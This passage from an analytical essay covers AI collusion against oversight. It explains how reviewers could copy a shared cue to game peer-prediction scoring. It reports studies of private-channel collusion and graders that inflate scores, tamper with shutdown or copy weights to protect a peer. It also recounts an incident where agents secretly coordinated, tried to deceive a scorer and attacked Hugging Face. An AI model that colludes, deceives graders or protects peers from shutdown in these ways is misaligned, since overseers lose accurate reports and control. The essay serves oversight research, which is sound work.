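Suppose A and B stop examining the programs and instead answer "flaw" or "no flaw" according to a random cue that both can see, such as whether a scrambling formula turns the file's name into an odd or an even number. They agree every time. Once the expert has learned this, seeing A's answer raises the probability the expert gives to B's answer from 50% to 100%. Each reviewer earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit per program, about ten times what honest reviewers earn, and the overseer learns nothing about the programs.

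This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only lies that a participant computes from its own answer. The cue comes from outside.

The reviewers get the full bit only if the expert has learned their pattern. In the researchers' setup, the expert has a chance to learn it because it reads the source's and target's answers to three earlier questions before making a prediction. Three matches would be weak evidence of copying, since honest reviewers match three times in a row 31% of the time. But the reviewers gain from copying even before the expert learns the pattern, because an expert that expects honest reviewers to agree 68% of the time already gives 0.44 bits for every match. With a less obvious pattern, in which B follows the cue and A answers the opposite, each reviewer would lose 0.64 bits per program until the expert learned it.

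The expert must also be unable to work out the cue, or it would predict B's answer without A's help and A would earn nothing. For the same reason, two reviewers that pass every program earn nothing, unlike in the earlier reviewer game. A weak expert would probably miss more cues than a strong one. This could be a serious drawback of the small experts that did well against ordinary deception, but the experiments did not test it.

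Reviewers who copy a shared cue don't need to threaten or punish each other to keep the copying going, because the overseer's own scoring rule lowers the score of one that stops. Suppose the expert is 98% sure that the two answers will match, so each copier earns 0.97 bits. If A goes back to honest work, it matches B only half the time, and its average score drops to −1.84 bits. A therefore does best to keep copying, even if it is myopic and will never meet B again.

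The audits for pricing agents would miss this collusion. If an overseer forced A to answer honestly in a copy of the session, B's later answers would not change, so the overseer would see no retaliation. A's regret would be zero, because honest answers would have earned it less. Test questions with known answers would expose the pair, since each would be right only half the time.

The reviewers would still need to settle on the same cue. Copies of one model might do so without communicating, much as sellers that take advice from a shared model can move towards the same prices. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* shows that when careful evaluation takes effort and participants can coordinate on easily observed signals, such as an item's label or picture, peer prediction always has uninformative equilibria. It then considers using a limited number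 of known answers to address this.

The bonus for a correct answer would have to be large. Suppose an overseer checks one answer in 20. Honest reviewers are right 80% of the time and copiers 50%, so honesty earns the bonus on an extra 30% of the checked answers. The bonus must be worth about 60 bits for the pair to earn more by working honestly than by copying. If the expert is 98% sure of a match, the bonus must be worth nearly 190 bits to make one reviewer abandon the cue while the other keeps following it.

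### Two or three deceivers out of four

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover collusion, but they tested what happens when more participants deceive. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, with one, two or three of them told to give false but convincing answers. The table shows which behaviour scored higher.

| Deceivers out of four | 7-billion expert, actual scores | 0.36-billion expert, actual scores | 0.36-billion expert, score after switching |
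|---|---|---|---|
| One | Honesty | Honesty | Honesty |
| Two | Deception | Honesty | Honesty |
| Three | Deception | Mixed | Honesty |

The actual-score columns compare honest and deceptive participants in the same run. The last column compares one participant's score with what it would have earned if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same.

An honest participant can score lower than the deceivers yet higher than it would by deceiving, because the participants do not all face the same peers. With three deceivers and one honest participant, the honest one has three deceptive peers to help predict, while each deceiver has two deceptive peers and one honest one. Suppose the honest participant scores 3 and the deceivers average 4. An overseer who ranked the participants by score would trust the wrong ones. But if the honest participant would have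 scored only 2 by deceiving, it still has a reason to be honest.

Ranking depends on actual scores. If training rewarded a participant's own score, what it learned would depend on how that score compared with the one it would get after switching strategy. The training experiment used actual scores to pair the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from different participants. Only one of the four participants was deceptive, so most answers were honest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and two or more deceivers, the same procedure could have trained the model to deceive.

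Peer prediction is not simply a majority vote, though. In another test, with three honest and three deceptive models from three developers, weaker experts again did better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones.

The deceivers in these tests also did not try to coordinate. Each followed its own instruction to lie, and none had learned from its score. AIs that agreed on a cue, or on which lie to tell, would be a harder test.

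### Asking whether two answers share a source

Other methods replace the expert's probabilities with different measures of shared information. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* scores several judges, drawn from different base models, that evaluate another model's answers. Anthropic describes a related method that uses a single model. The method looks for labels that are logically consistent and predictable from one another, then trains the model on them.

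In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask an AI critic whether two responses come from the same source, for example whether two summaries describe the same article. The score is the share of same-source pairs the critic identifies correctly, plus the share of different-source pairs it identifies correctly, minus 1. A critic that is right about 90% of same-source pairs and 80% of different-source pairs gives a score of 0.7.

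The method was tested on ten sets of translations, summaries, and reviews of scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses under about 30 different instructions, some of which told it to distort the content or make little effort. On the translations and summaries, the method ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair with one bad response 70 to 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the reviews of scientific papers, the task closest to an overseer's, it did so only 54% of the time.

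When the researchers added odd capital letters, tags, padding or repeated markers to summaries of Reddit posts, the method still ranked the pairs correctly 71 to 76% of the time. A judge that could see the original post and compared the responses' quality was correct 54 to 67% of the time.

Reviewers would gain less from copying a shared cue under this score. Suppose the critic classifies a pair as genuine whenever the two yes-or-no answers match. Honest reviewers' answers match 68% of the time on the same program and 50% on different ones, so their score is 0.68 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.18. Reviewers that copy the cue score 1 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.50. Copying scores nearly three times as high as honest reviewing, compared with ten times under the logarithmic score, so the incentive to copy is smaller but remains.

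Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee explicitly excludes participants that share a source of randomness. They also did not test AIs that pad their responses with details from the source material to increase the overlap. They say this padding could raise scores while making the responses worse. Their own alterations raised the average score by up to 0.11. In their theoretical game, the critic earns the sum of the participants' scores, so a critic that learned from this reward could also gain from the padding.

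### Strangers who trade good reviews

Human reviewers also collude, but their arrangements are easier to break than a shared cue. At large computer science conferences, reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and software uses the bids to assign them. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public posts in which reviewers invite strangers to bid on each other's papers and score them highly.

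In their model of a single conference, neither reviewer would keep the deal. Once A has B's paper, writing an inflated review takes effort and risks a sanction. A's benefit depends only on what B writes about A's paper, which A's review can no longer affect. Both therefore do better to review honestly, however valuable an accepted paper is. Since each can foresee this, neither has a reason to bid on the other's paper or to answer the post.

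Xing and Brian argue that three things hold the deals together in practice. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every two or three months, and the online groups remember who kept their word. If a broken promise ends the partnership, reviewers can sustain the deal when the weight they put on the next conference is at least

δ* = (dπ + cₑ)/b + c_b/(ρb)

Here b is the value of receiving an inflated review, d is the chance that the venue detects one, and π is the sanction. Writing an inflated review takes effort cₑ, using up a bid means a loss of c_b, and a bid leads to the desired assignment with probability ρ.

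The formula shows why AI-written reviews could make these deals more stable. Suppose the venue catches 10% of inflated reviews and 31% of bids succeed. With the paper's assumed sanction and costs, δ* is about 0.96 if reviewers write by hand and 0.64 if they use a language model. At the paper's assumed weight of 0.85 for the next conference, only the deal between reviewers who use a language model would last.

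Conferences don't publish their bids or assignments, so Xing and Brian tested the deals in a simulated conference with 6,000 papers. They assumed several important values, including the sanction. They tried four kinds of detector, each set to flag 5% of honest reviewers. None had an F₁ score above 0.322, where 1 means finding every colluder without accusing anyone else.

Random assignment worked better. It limits the chance that any reviewer gets a particular paper, which makes deals less valuable and harder for colluders to enforce. Bids are private, so if your partner doesn't receive your paper, you can't tell whether they were unlucky or never bid for it. Before randomization, the most effective colluders could tolerate three to five such failures in a row and still deter cheating. Afterwards, they had to tolerate at least seven to avoid ending too many partnerships in which both sides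 had kept the deal, but tolerating more than five made cheating worthwhile. Honest reviewers' papers matched their expertise almost as well as before, at 96.8% of the best possible level.

Hidden bids give the overseer this advantage only if reviewers can influence what they review. If every possible partner followed the same cue, random assignment would do little to hinder two AIs that rely on it, because neither has to check that the other kept a promise.

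The damage in the simulation was also hard to see. A simple deal between two reviewers raised each one's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded with the most sophisticated strategy, they pushed out 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations. The replacements were almost as good, so an overseer who tracked only average quality would not notice the collusion.

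## Coordination that no reward explains: shared tasks, AI reviewers and the July 2026 incident

The arguments about debate, market making and peer prediction mostly assume that each AI pursues its own score. An AI that also cares what happens to another AI could treat it leniently without any threat or later reward.

Suppose each reviewer in the reviewer game values a point for its partner at w times a point for itself. If the partner is lenient, leniency is worth 3 + 3w and reporting is worth 5, so the reviewer prefers leniency when w exceeds 2/3. If the partner reports, leniency is worth 5w and reporting is worth 1 + w, so the reviewer prefers leniency when w exceeds 1/4. When w is above 2/3, each reviewer is therefore lenient whatever the other does, even if it is myopic and the two never meet again.

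### A private channel between two teammates

*Colosseum* looks for this kind of favouritism in teams. Language-model agents share a task, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. They exchange messages over several rounds, then each commits to its own choices. The team's reward is the sum of its members' rewards.

Nakamura and colleagues describe an agent's effective aim as

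(1 − λ) × the team's objective + λ × the coalition's objective

An agent with λ = 0 works only for the team, and one with λ = 1 works only for its coalition. The models never calculate λ. The paper defines unprompted collusion as a case where λ is zero according to the agents' instructions but above zero according to their behaviour, which means they favoured each other without being asked to.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents in a team a private channel, left their cooperative instructions unchanged, and compared the results with teams that had only a public channel. To see whether the pair benefited, they calculated how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. If the pair could have earned an average of 1 point more each and their teammates 3, the pair's advantage was 2. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion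 from 0 to 5.

They ran this on 19 models, and then again with instructions telling the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

| Models out of 19 in which | Private channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| The collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |

The paper concludes that most models have a propensity to collude when given a private channel, but the count in the first column only weakly supports this. If the channel made no difference, the advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more rises out of 19 would happen by chance about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instruction is much clearer.

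A private channel also helps two agents plan, whatever their goals. In one example from an unprompted pair, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to communicate. The unprompted pairs also did little harm to the team's overall result.

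#### Plans that came to nothing

Some agents planned to collude in their messages but then made choices that did not favour the coalition, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the collusion rating and the pair's advantage were weakly negatively correlated (−0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it). An overseer who read only the messages would have accused the wrong pairs about as often as the right ones.

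Colluding well was difficult. In the software task, pairs tried to influence their teammates by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, these attempts more than doubled the reward the colluders missed out on, because both went for the same job. Pairs gained a larger advantage when they were simply told to maximise their joint reward than when their instructions encouraged deception and manipulation.

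A coalition's success also depended on which agents were in it. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the shared supplies. Coalitions that included this agent usually achieved their assigned goal, whether that was to benefit quietly or to damage the whole system. Coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they had fewer useful actions. An AI reviewer with sole access to some of the evidence would have similar power over an overseer.

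### Graders that protect the AI they grade

The software and hospital agents were teammates, so some favouritism is unsurprising. An AI grader is closer to the reviewers in an oversight market. In 2026, Potter and colleagues studied whether an AI grader judges another AI more leniently when a bad verdict would get that AI shut down. They call this behaviour peer preservation.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the design. In one scenario, a model scores 20 answers from another AI, which the researchers designed to fail. In another, it grades a financial report that deserves a C, a grade that leads to shutdown. The model learns from a company file or a stored memory how well it has worked with the other AI, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers then check whether the model inflates scores, tampers with the shutdown setting,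 or copies the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a safe server. They also check whether it behaves properly only when it believes someone is watching.

The instructions contain no request for leniency. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention peer preservation (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

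The replication tested five of the original eight models, with at least 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust score. It covered only behaviours for which the original study had found a significant effect. Graders favoured their peers at every trust level, and in most scenarios they favoured them more when trust was higher. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones. Those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and the original researchers also got different results when they reran that model with their setup unchanged. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

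The replication's most informative test replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the graders were about as lenient towards the human as towards the AI. This counts against the idea that AIs are loyal to their own kind. A general reluctance to seriously harm a colleague would explain the results just as well, and although that motive is more sympathetic, the overseer still gets a false grade.

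Some Claude models instead refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. A refusal is inconvenient, but the overseer can see it.

Training does not seem to remove the behaviour easily. The replication tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Its rates for the four behaviours summed to 16.3, then 17.5, then 15.1. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, but the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a developer who checked only for copied weights would have overestimated the improvement.

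The grader in these scenarios is told that a low score will end the other AI, and it is given a history with that AI. In ordinary review, an AI that reports a bug usually has no reason to expect anything so drastic. An overseer could therefore reduce this kind of leniency by not telling reviewers the consequences of a bad verdict, though a capable reviewer might guess them. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, did some of the scoring, and the researchers checked 50 of its judgments by hand.

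### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents cooperated during an evaluation that was supposed to keep them apart. The evaluation tested hacking skills, and each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. According to the evaluation's designers, this was impossible for roughly 30 to 40% of the programs.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company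 Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were trying more to learn how the automatic scorer worked than to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers they needed. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI had never set it up to do, so they tried to deceive it.

The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others passed work on. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

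#### Why this was not a cartel

These agents communicated constantly, whereas tacit collusion works without communication. They also weren't competing, since each had its own task and could pass without hurting another's result. They benefited from sharing information, so an agent that left the group would have lost its help and gained nothing by undercutting it. The group therefore didn't need anything like the threat of a price war to keep its members.

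By Harrington's definition, then, this was not collusion, though it fits the broader one that Hammond and colleagues use.

An agent's interest in its own score explains part of this behaviour, since any agent with an impossible task would benefit from a general way to fool the scorer. It does not easily explain why some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts. Some of these volunteers had little to lose, because other agents deliberately recruited those that were nearly out of time or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so an earlier reward may have taught them a habit that they carried into a setting where it was unwelcome. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

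#### An investigation that relied on AI reviewers

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

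These AI reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The first reviewer did not plainly say this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first had made it sound *too* concerning, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

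Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either reviewer meant to mislead them, but they could not rule it out. The reviewers also made ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data. Nobody gave the same transcripts to a different model or to people with enough time to read them, so we can't tell how much of the reviewers' charitable reading came from reviewing closely related models. Still, this is a real case of humans relying on AI reviewers whose work they could only spot-check.

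The findings also warrant caution because OpenAI could redact the report, and because the investigators say that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outsiders influenced some of their decisions about how to write it. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions.

### Would more capable AIs collude?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expect schemes that set AIs against each other to fail. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the overseer to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children have a chest of treasure and can pay the sociopaths to inform on each other, but only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest.

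The argument can be put in terms of payoffs. Suppose an AI earns R for exposing a plot, and its share of a successful plot is worth V. If the plot would succeed with probability p, the AI does better to expose it only when

R > pV

With R = 10 and V = 1,000, an AI does better by exposing the plot only if the plot has less than a 1% chance of success. More capable AIs would be more likely to succeed, while the overseer can offer only what it controls. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the temptation would be greatest when the AIs were close to helping humans build an aligned superintelligence, since they would not get another chance.

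Drexler made the opposite case in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he later adapted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He wants systems to have many different participants and to be designed so that a plot fails unless everyone keeps quiet. Information should flow through few channels, and each AI should make a single decision while seeing little of what the others do and knowing little about the wider situation. He thinks developers will often want these conditions anyway. For example, a fixed model that answers separate questions does not remember the previous one.

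Differences between the AIs make a plot harder to keep secret. If each of 20 AIs has an independent 5% chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret only 36% of the time, compared with 90% for two AIs. But if the AIs are copies that always make the same choice, it stays secret 95% of the time, no matter how many there are.

#### What the evidence says about each side

The July incident supports Yudkowsky and Soares in one respect. The agents found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not intended, and most of those on the board joined the attack without any human telling them to. But nobody was rewarding these agents for exposing each other, so the incident does not show that they would have turned down such a reward. They also never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

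There is also no clear sign yet that collusion increases with ability. In the replication of the shutdown experiments, larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning time increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2. These results don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who are talking about far more capable AIs that might understand that they have much more to gain.

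The incident also fits Drexler's account fairly well. Almost all the agents were copies of one model, they could communicate freely and see each other's work, and one agent's refusal did not stop the rest. Of his safeguards, only a large number of participants was clearly present, and it did not help. But OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, which makes his claim that collusion is "readily" avoidable look optimistic. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to review its own copies' transcripts, which suggests that practical pressures can discourage the use of different models.

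The shutdown experiments are harder to reconcile with Drexler's argument. A grader can inflate a score without a partner, messages or a later round. Erasing the grader's memory would remove the effect of a good working relationship, but graders were lenient even towards AIs they had reason to distrust. Using a different model as the grader may not help much either, if models are as lenient towards humans as they are towards other AIs.

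Limiting communication also makes it harder for honest agents to check what they are told. When agents in *Colosseum* spread false claims about several teammates, honest agents in close contact with the rest of the team often rejected the claims because they could check them with others. Agents in sparser networks had fewer ways to check.

Neither side can cite a direct test yet. The teams in *Colosseum* were mostly copies of one model, the graders in the shutdown experiments worked alone, and the agents in the July incident had no reward for informing on each other.

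## Remedies: penalties, rewards for reporting, and varied participants

Governments fight cartels by fining the members, rewarding those who confess and helping new competitors enter. Researchers have begun to test similar measures on AI agents, mostly in simulated product markets, but a recent test involves AIs that check each other's work.

### Published rules with fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) puts pairs of language models in charge of two firms that make the same two products. In each round, a firm decides how many units of each product to make, up to 100 in total. The more the firms make of a product, the lower its price. Each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs are reversed. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product it can make for less. Calculated from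 the demand formula, a firm's profit is about $1,444 per round at the Nash benchmark and $1,800 if the pair divides the market completely.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, in six pairings. They compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- **No rules.** The agents' instructions were to maximise long-run profit.
- **A prohibition.** The prompt also forbade the agents to coordinate, divide the market or restrict output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them.
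- **Enforced rules.** Ordinary software watched the production figures for signs of collusion, such as specialisation. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. In every round, each agent read its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

The fines follow a simple condition. If p is the probability that the software catches a colluding firm and S is what the firm then loses, collusion does not pay when

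pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, here about $356 per round. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, so the software would have to catch the firm at least 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, 20% would be enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe) by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the Nash level.

| | No rules | Prohibition | Enforced rules |
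|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Larger firm's share of a product* | 89% | 86% | 76% |

*\*The author's conversion from the average concentration in the paper. The share is 64% at the Nash benchmark.*

Enforced rules lowered the average tier by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules, and lowered it in all six pairings. The prohibition made little difference on average. It lowered the tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

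The threat of fines did not stop the agents from breaking the rules. The software issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the notices repeatedly told the agents to make both products. A condition with the same notices and no fines would have helped answer this.

The tiers also measure how firms divide a market, not what buyers pay. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this one replicates, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did this with opposite products, the run would count as severe collusion, even though the price would be $57.50, below the Nash price of $63.33. An overseer could make a similar mistake by fining reviewers whenever their verdicts agree, since honest reviewers often agree too.

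Fines should probably grow with the harm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a model by Harrington in which fixed fines alone leave a cartel's long-run price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge reduce it. A fixed fine is the same however high the price is, so it gives an existing cartel no reason to charge less. By the same logic, a flat penalty for lenient reviews would give a reviewer no extra reason to report the most serious lapses.

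### Logging, revising and blocking prices

An overseer can also intervene before a decision takes effect. Anto and Vazquez's *Oversight is Not Compliance* tested three forms of oversight in a market with two sellers: logging the agents' behaviour without interfering, giving an agent one chance to revise its price, and vetoing the price.

The best method depended on the model. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three methods.

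Anto and Vazquez attribute the differences to how each model's notes described the regulator's limit. In DeepSeek-Chat V3's notes, the limit was a target to overshoot, and in GPT-5.4 mini's, it was a ceiling to stay just under. Claude Sonnet 4's notes described the limit as if the model had discovered it in the market. These patterns fit the results well, but they come from only three models.

The agents wrote private notes, gave a public justification for each price, and answered a direct question about their strategy with a flag. Sometimes the public justification left out strategic reasoning found in the notes, and sometimes the notes did not reveal the strategy either. The flag was the clearest of the three, but none was reliable. Logging what agents write is therefore a weak safeguard, which agrees with Lee and Park's findings.

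A veto also needs a limit, which a regulator can set only if it knows the approximate competitive price. An overseer of AI reviewers usually does not know how many lapses exist. If it rejected every review that reported fewer than two lapses, a model that behaved like GPT-5.4 mini might report exactly two and let the rest through.

### A participant that does not go along

Keppo and colleagues found that mixing different agents sometimes lowers prices. In the experiment with fines, however, mixing models had little effect on collusion. Without rules, pairs of different models averaged between 2.93 and 3.60 on the collusion scale, and pairs of the same model between 2.80 and 3.20. A different model may be just as likely to collude, so it could matter more whether a participant's strategy makes collusion hard to sustain.

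*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens when a seller replaces its AI agent with a person who sets the price. The model has N sellers of the same product. The cheapest seller gets all the customers, and prices range from 0, the competitive level, to 1. At first, every seller has an AI agent, and the agents' strategies are in equilibrium. The person then uses a no-regret strategy, a simple rule that earns, in the long run, about as much as the best fixed price would have.

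Suppose the seller with the lowest profit makes the switch.

1. The sellers' profits add up to at most 1 per round, so this seller was earning at most 1/N.
2. The other agents keep their strategies. Since the original strategies were in equilibrium, switching can't pay, so the person earns at most 1/N too.
3. If the person had always charged some price p, they would have won every round in which all the rivals charged more than p. Their no-regret strategy earns about as much as that would have, so such rounds can make up at most 1/(pN) of the total.
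4. High prices must therefore be rare. Adding up this limit over all values of p gives an average market price of at most (1 + ln N)/N.

This limit is 0.85 for two sellers, 0.52 for five and 0.33 for ten. It falls in much the same way if the switch is made by any seller whose profit is at or below the median. If M sellers switch, the price can be at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the other agents do. That maximum is 0.74 when two sellers switch and 0.09 when five do.

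The price can still stay close to 1 in two cases. The first is when the seller with the highest profit switches, because the other agents may be threatening each other more than they threaten that seller. The second is when the agents know that a person has joined and choose new strategies in response. They can keep their own prices high and let the person undercut them slightly and win. An overseer who brings in an independent participant might therefore want to conceal which participant is independent.

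The reviewer game favours the overseer more than this market does. Reporting earns a reviewer more whatever its partner does, so a no-regret reviewer would soon report almost every time, and its partner would then do best to report as well. But a no-regret newcomer affects only the AIs it works with. If ten AIs review each other in five fixed pairs, a newcomer in one pair leaves the other four as lenient as before.

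### Replacing an AI that has already colluded

An overseer that discovers collusion might replace one of the AIs or stop rewarding the behaviour. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both responses on pairs of language models that check each other's work.

In each episode, both agents decide whether a piece of code has a bug, exchange short messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has seen its partner's complete log, but the logs have at least 2,000 characters and the messages can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. However, an agent earns 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting incorrect work, which usually favours accepting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

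This is not collusion in the strict sense, since neither agent punishes the other for rejecting. The rule-breaking is also fairly understandable, because the agents could not have obtained the logs. The experiment is useful because Cahyono then continued each saved history under different conditions. There were 15 histories for each of three models, each saved once a pair had accepted each other's work twice.

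| Share of episodes in which both agents accepted | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was the same size as the reward for a correct verdict, so it only cancelled the gain from accepting good work. A larger penalty might have worked better. The audit message, which named the violation, had a large effect on only one model.

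When one agent was replaced and no rewards were given, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer always rejected it. When rewards were given, the newcomer often learned to accept it too. With GPT-6-Luna, mutual acceptance arose within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Mutual acceptance also arose in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

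Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners lost most of their coordination when they met new rivals, but these language models seem to accept summaries as good enough regardless of who sends them. When Cahyono erased just one part of their memory (the past messages, the private reflections or the reasons for earlier verdicts), mutual acceptance continued in eight of nine cases.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow by letting messages hold complete logs. The agents then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had made faulty. It is reassuring that these agents checked properly when they could. But this remedy would not help against reviewers that have the evidence and keep quiet because they are rewarded for leniency.

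### Paying for reports

Rewards for confession give a cartel's members a reason to report it. Idowu and colleagues cite a cartel of European truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. One member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving AIs similar immunity, or paying a bounty to an AI that reports another, but they have not tested either.

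The reviewer game shows how a bounty could work and how it could go wrong. *The calculations here are the author's.* Suppose the overseer pays a reviewer b extra points when it reports its partner's lapses and the partner reports nothing. A lone report then earns 5 + b instead of 5. If both reviewers report in every later round, leniency holds when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + b + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (2 + b)/(4 + b). With no bounty, the threshold is 0.5. A bounty of 4 raises it to 0.75, so leniency survives only between more patient reviewers.

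But the reviewers can also collect the bounty by taking turns. In one round A reports and B is lenient, and in the next they swap. The reviewer that reports earns 9 points and the other earns nothing, so each averages 4.5 a round, compared with 3 when both are lenient. The overseer pays a bounty every round and learns about only one AI's lapses, which is more than if both were lenient but half as much as if both reported.

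Taking turns is also easy to sustain. A reviewer whose turn it is to stay quiet could report instead and earn 1 point rather than nothing, but it would lose its future bounties. With b = 4, that loss deters reporting whenever δ is at least 0.125. With a bounty of 1 or less, taking turns would no longer beat leniency, but a bounty of 1 raises the threshold for leniency only to 0.6.

A better solution is to take the bounty from the reported reviewer. Its partner still earns 9 points, but the reported reviewer now loses 4, so the average from taking turns falls to 2.5.

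| With a bounty of 4 | Average points per round | Lowest δ at which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Both lenient | 3 | 0.75 |
| Taking turns, overseer pays | 4.5 | 0.125 |
| Taking turns, reported reviewer pays | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Both report | 1 | 0 |

Farming the bounty now earns less than leniency, so patient reviewers have no reason to do it. Reviewers with a δ between 0.625 and 0.75 are too impatient for leniency but could still take turns, since 2.5 points is better than 1. The overseer can shrink this group by raising the bounty, which no longer makes farming more profitable. With b = 16, taking turns requires a δ of at least 0.85, and leniency requires at least 0.9.

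Idowu and colleagues also describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee that protects the first colluding seller to cut its price. If its rivals retaliate by cutting theirs, the regulator makes up the first seller's lost revenue. Each seller then wants to cut first, and if they all return to competition at once, the regulator pays nothing. In the reviewer game, a guarantee of 3 points in every round after a lone report would make leniency fail at any δ, because the reporter gains 2 points at once and loses nothing later. However, retaliation in this game is accurate reporting, which the overseer wants to continue, so the overseer might have to pay the guarantee indefinitely.

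Bounties for reporting work only on AIs that sometimes report. A reviewer that never tries anything but leniency, just as some of Tran and Yu's pricing models never tried anything but high prices, will not learn that reporting is rewarded. If a forced-deviation test reveals no threat of retaliation behind the leniency, giving the reviewer examples of profitable reports during training would probably help more than raising the bounty.

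### Who pays, and whether a fine deters

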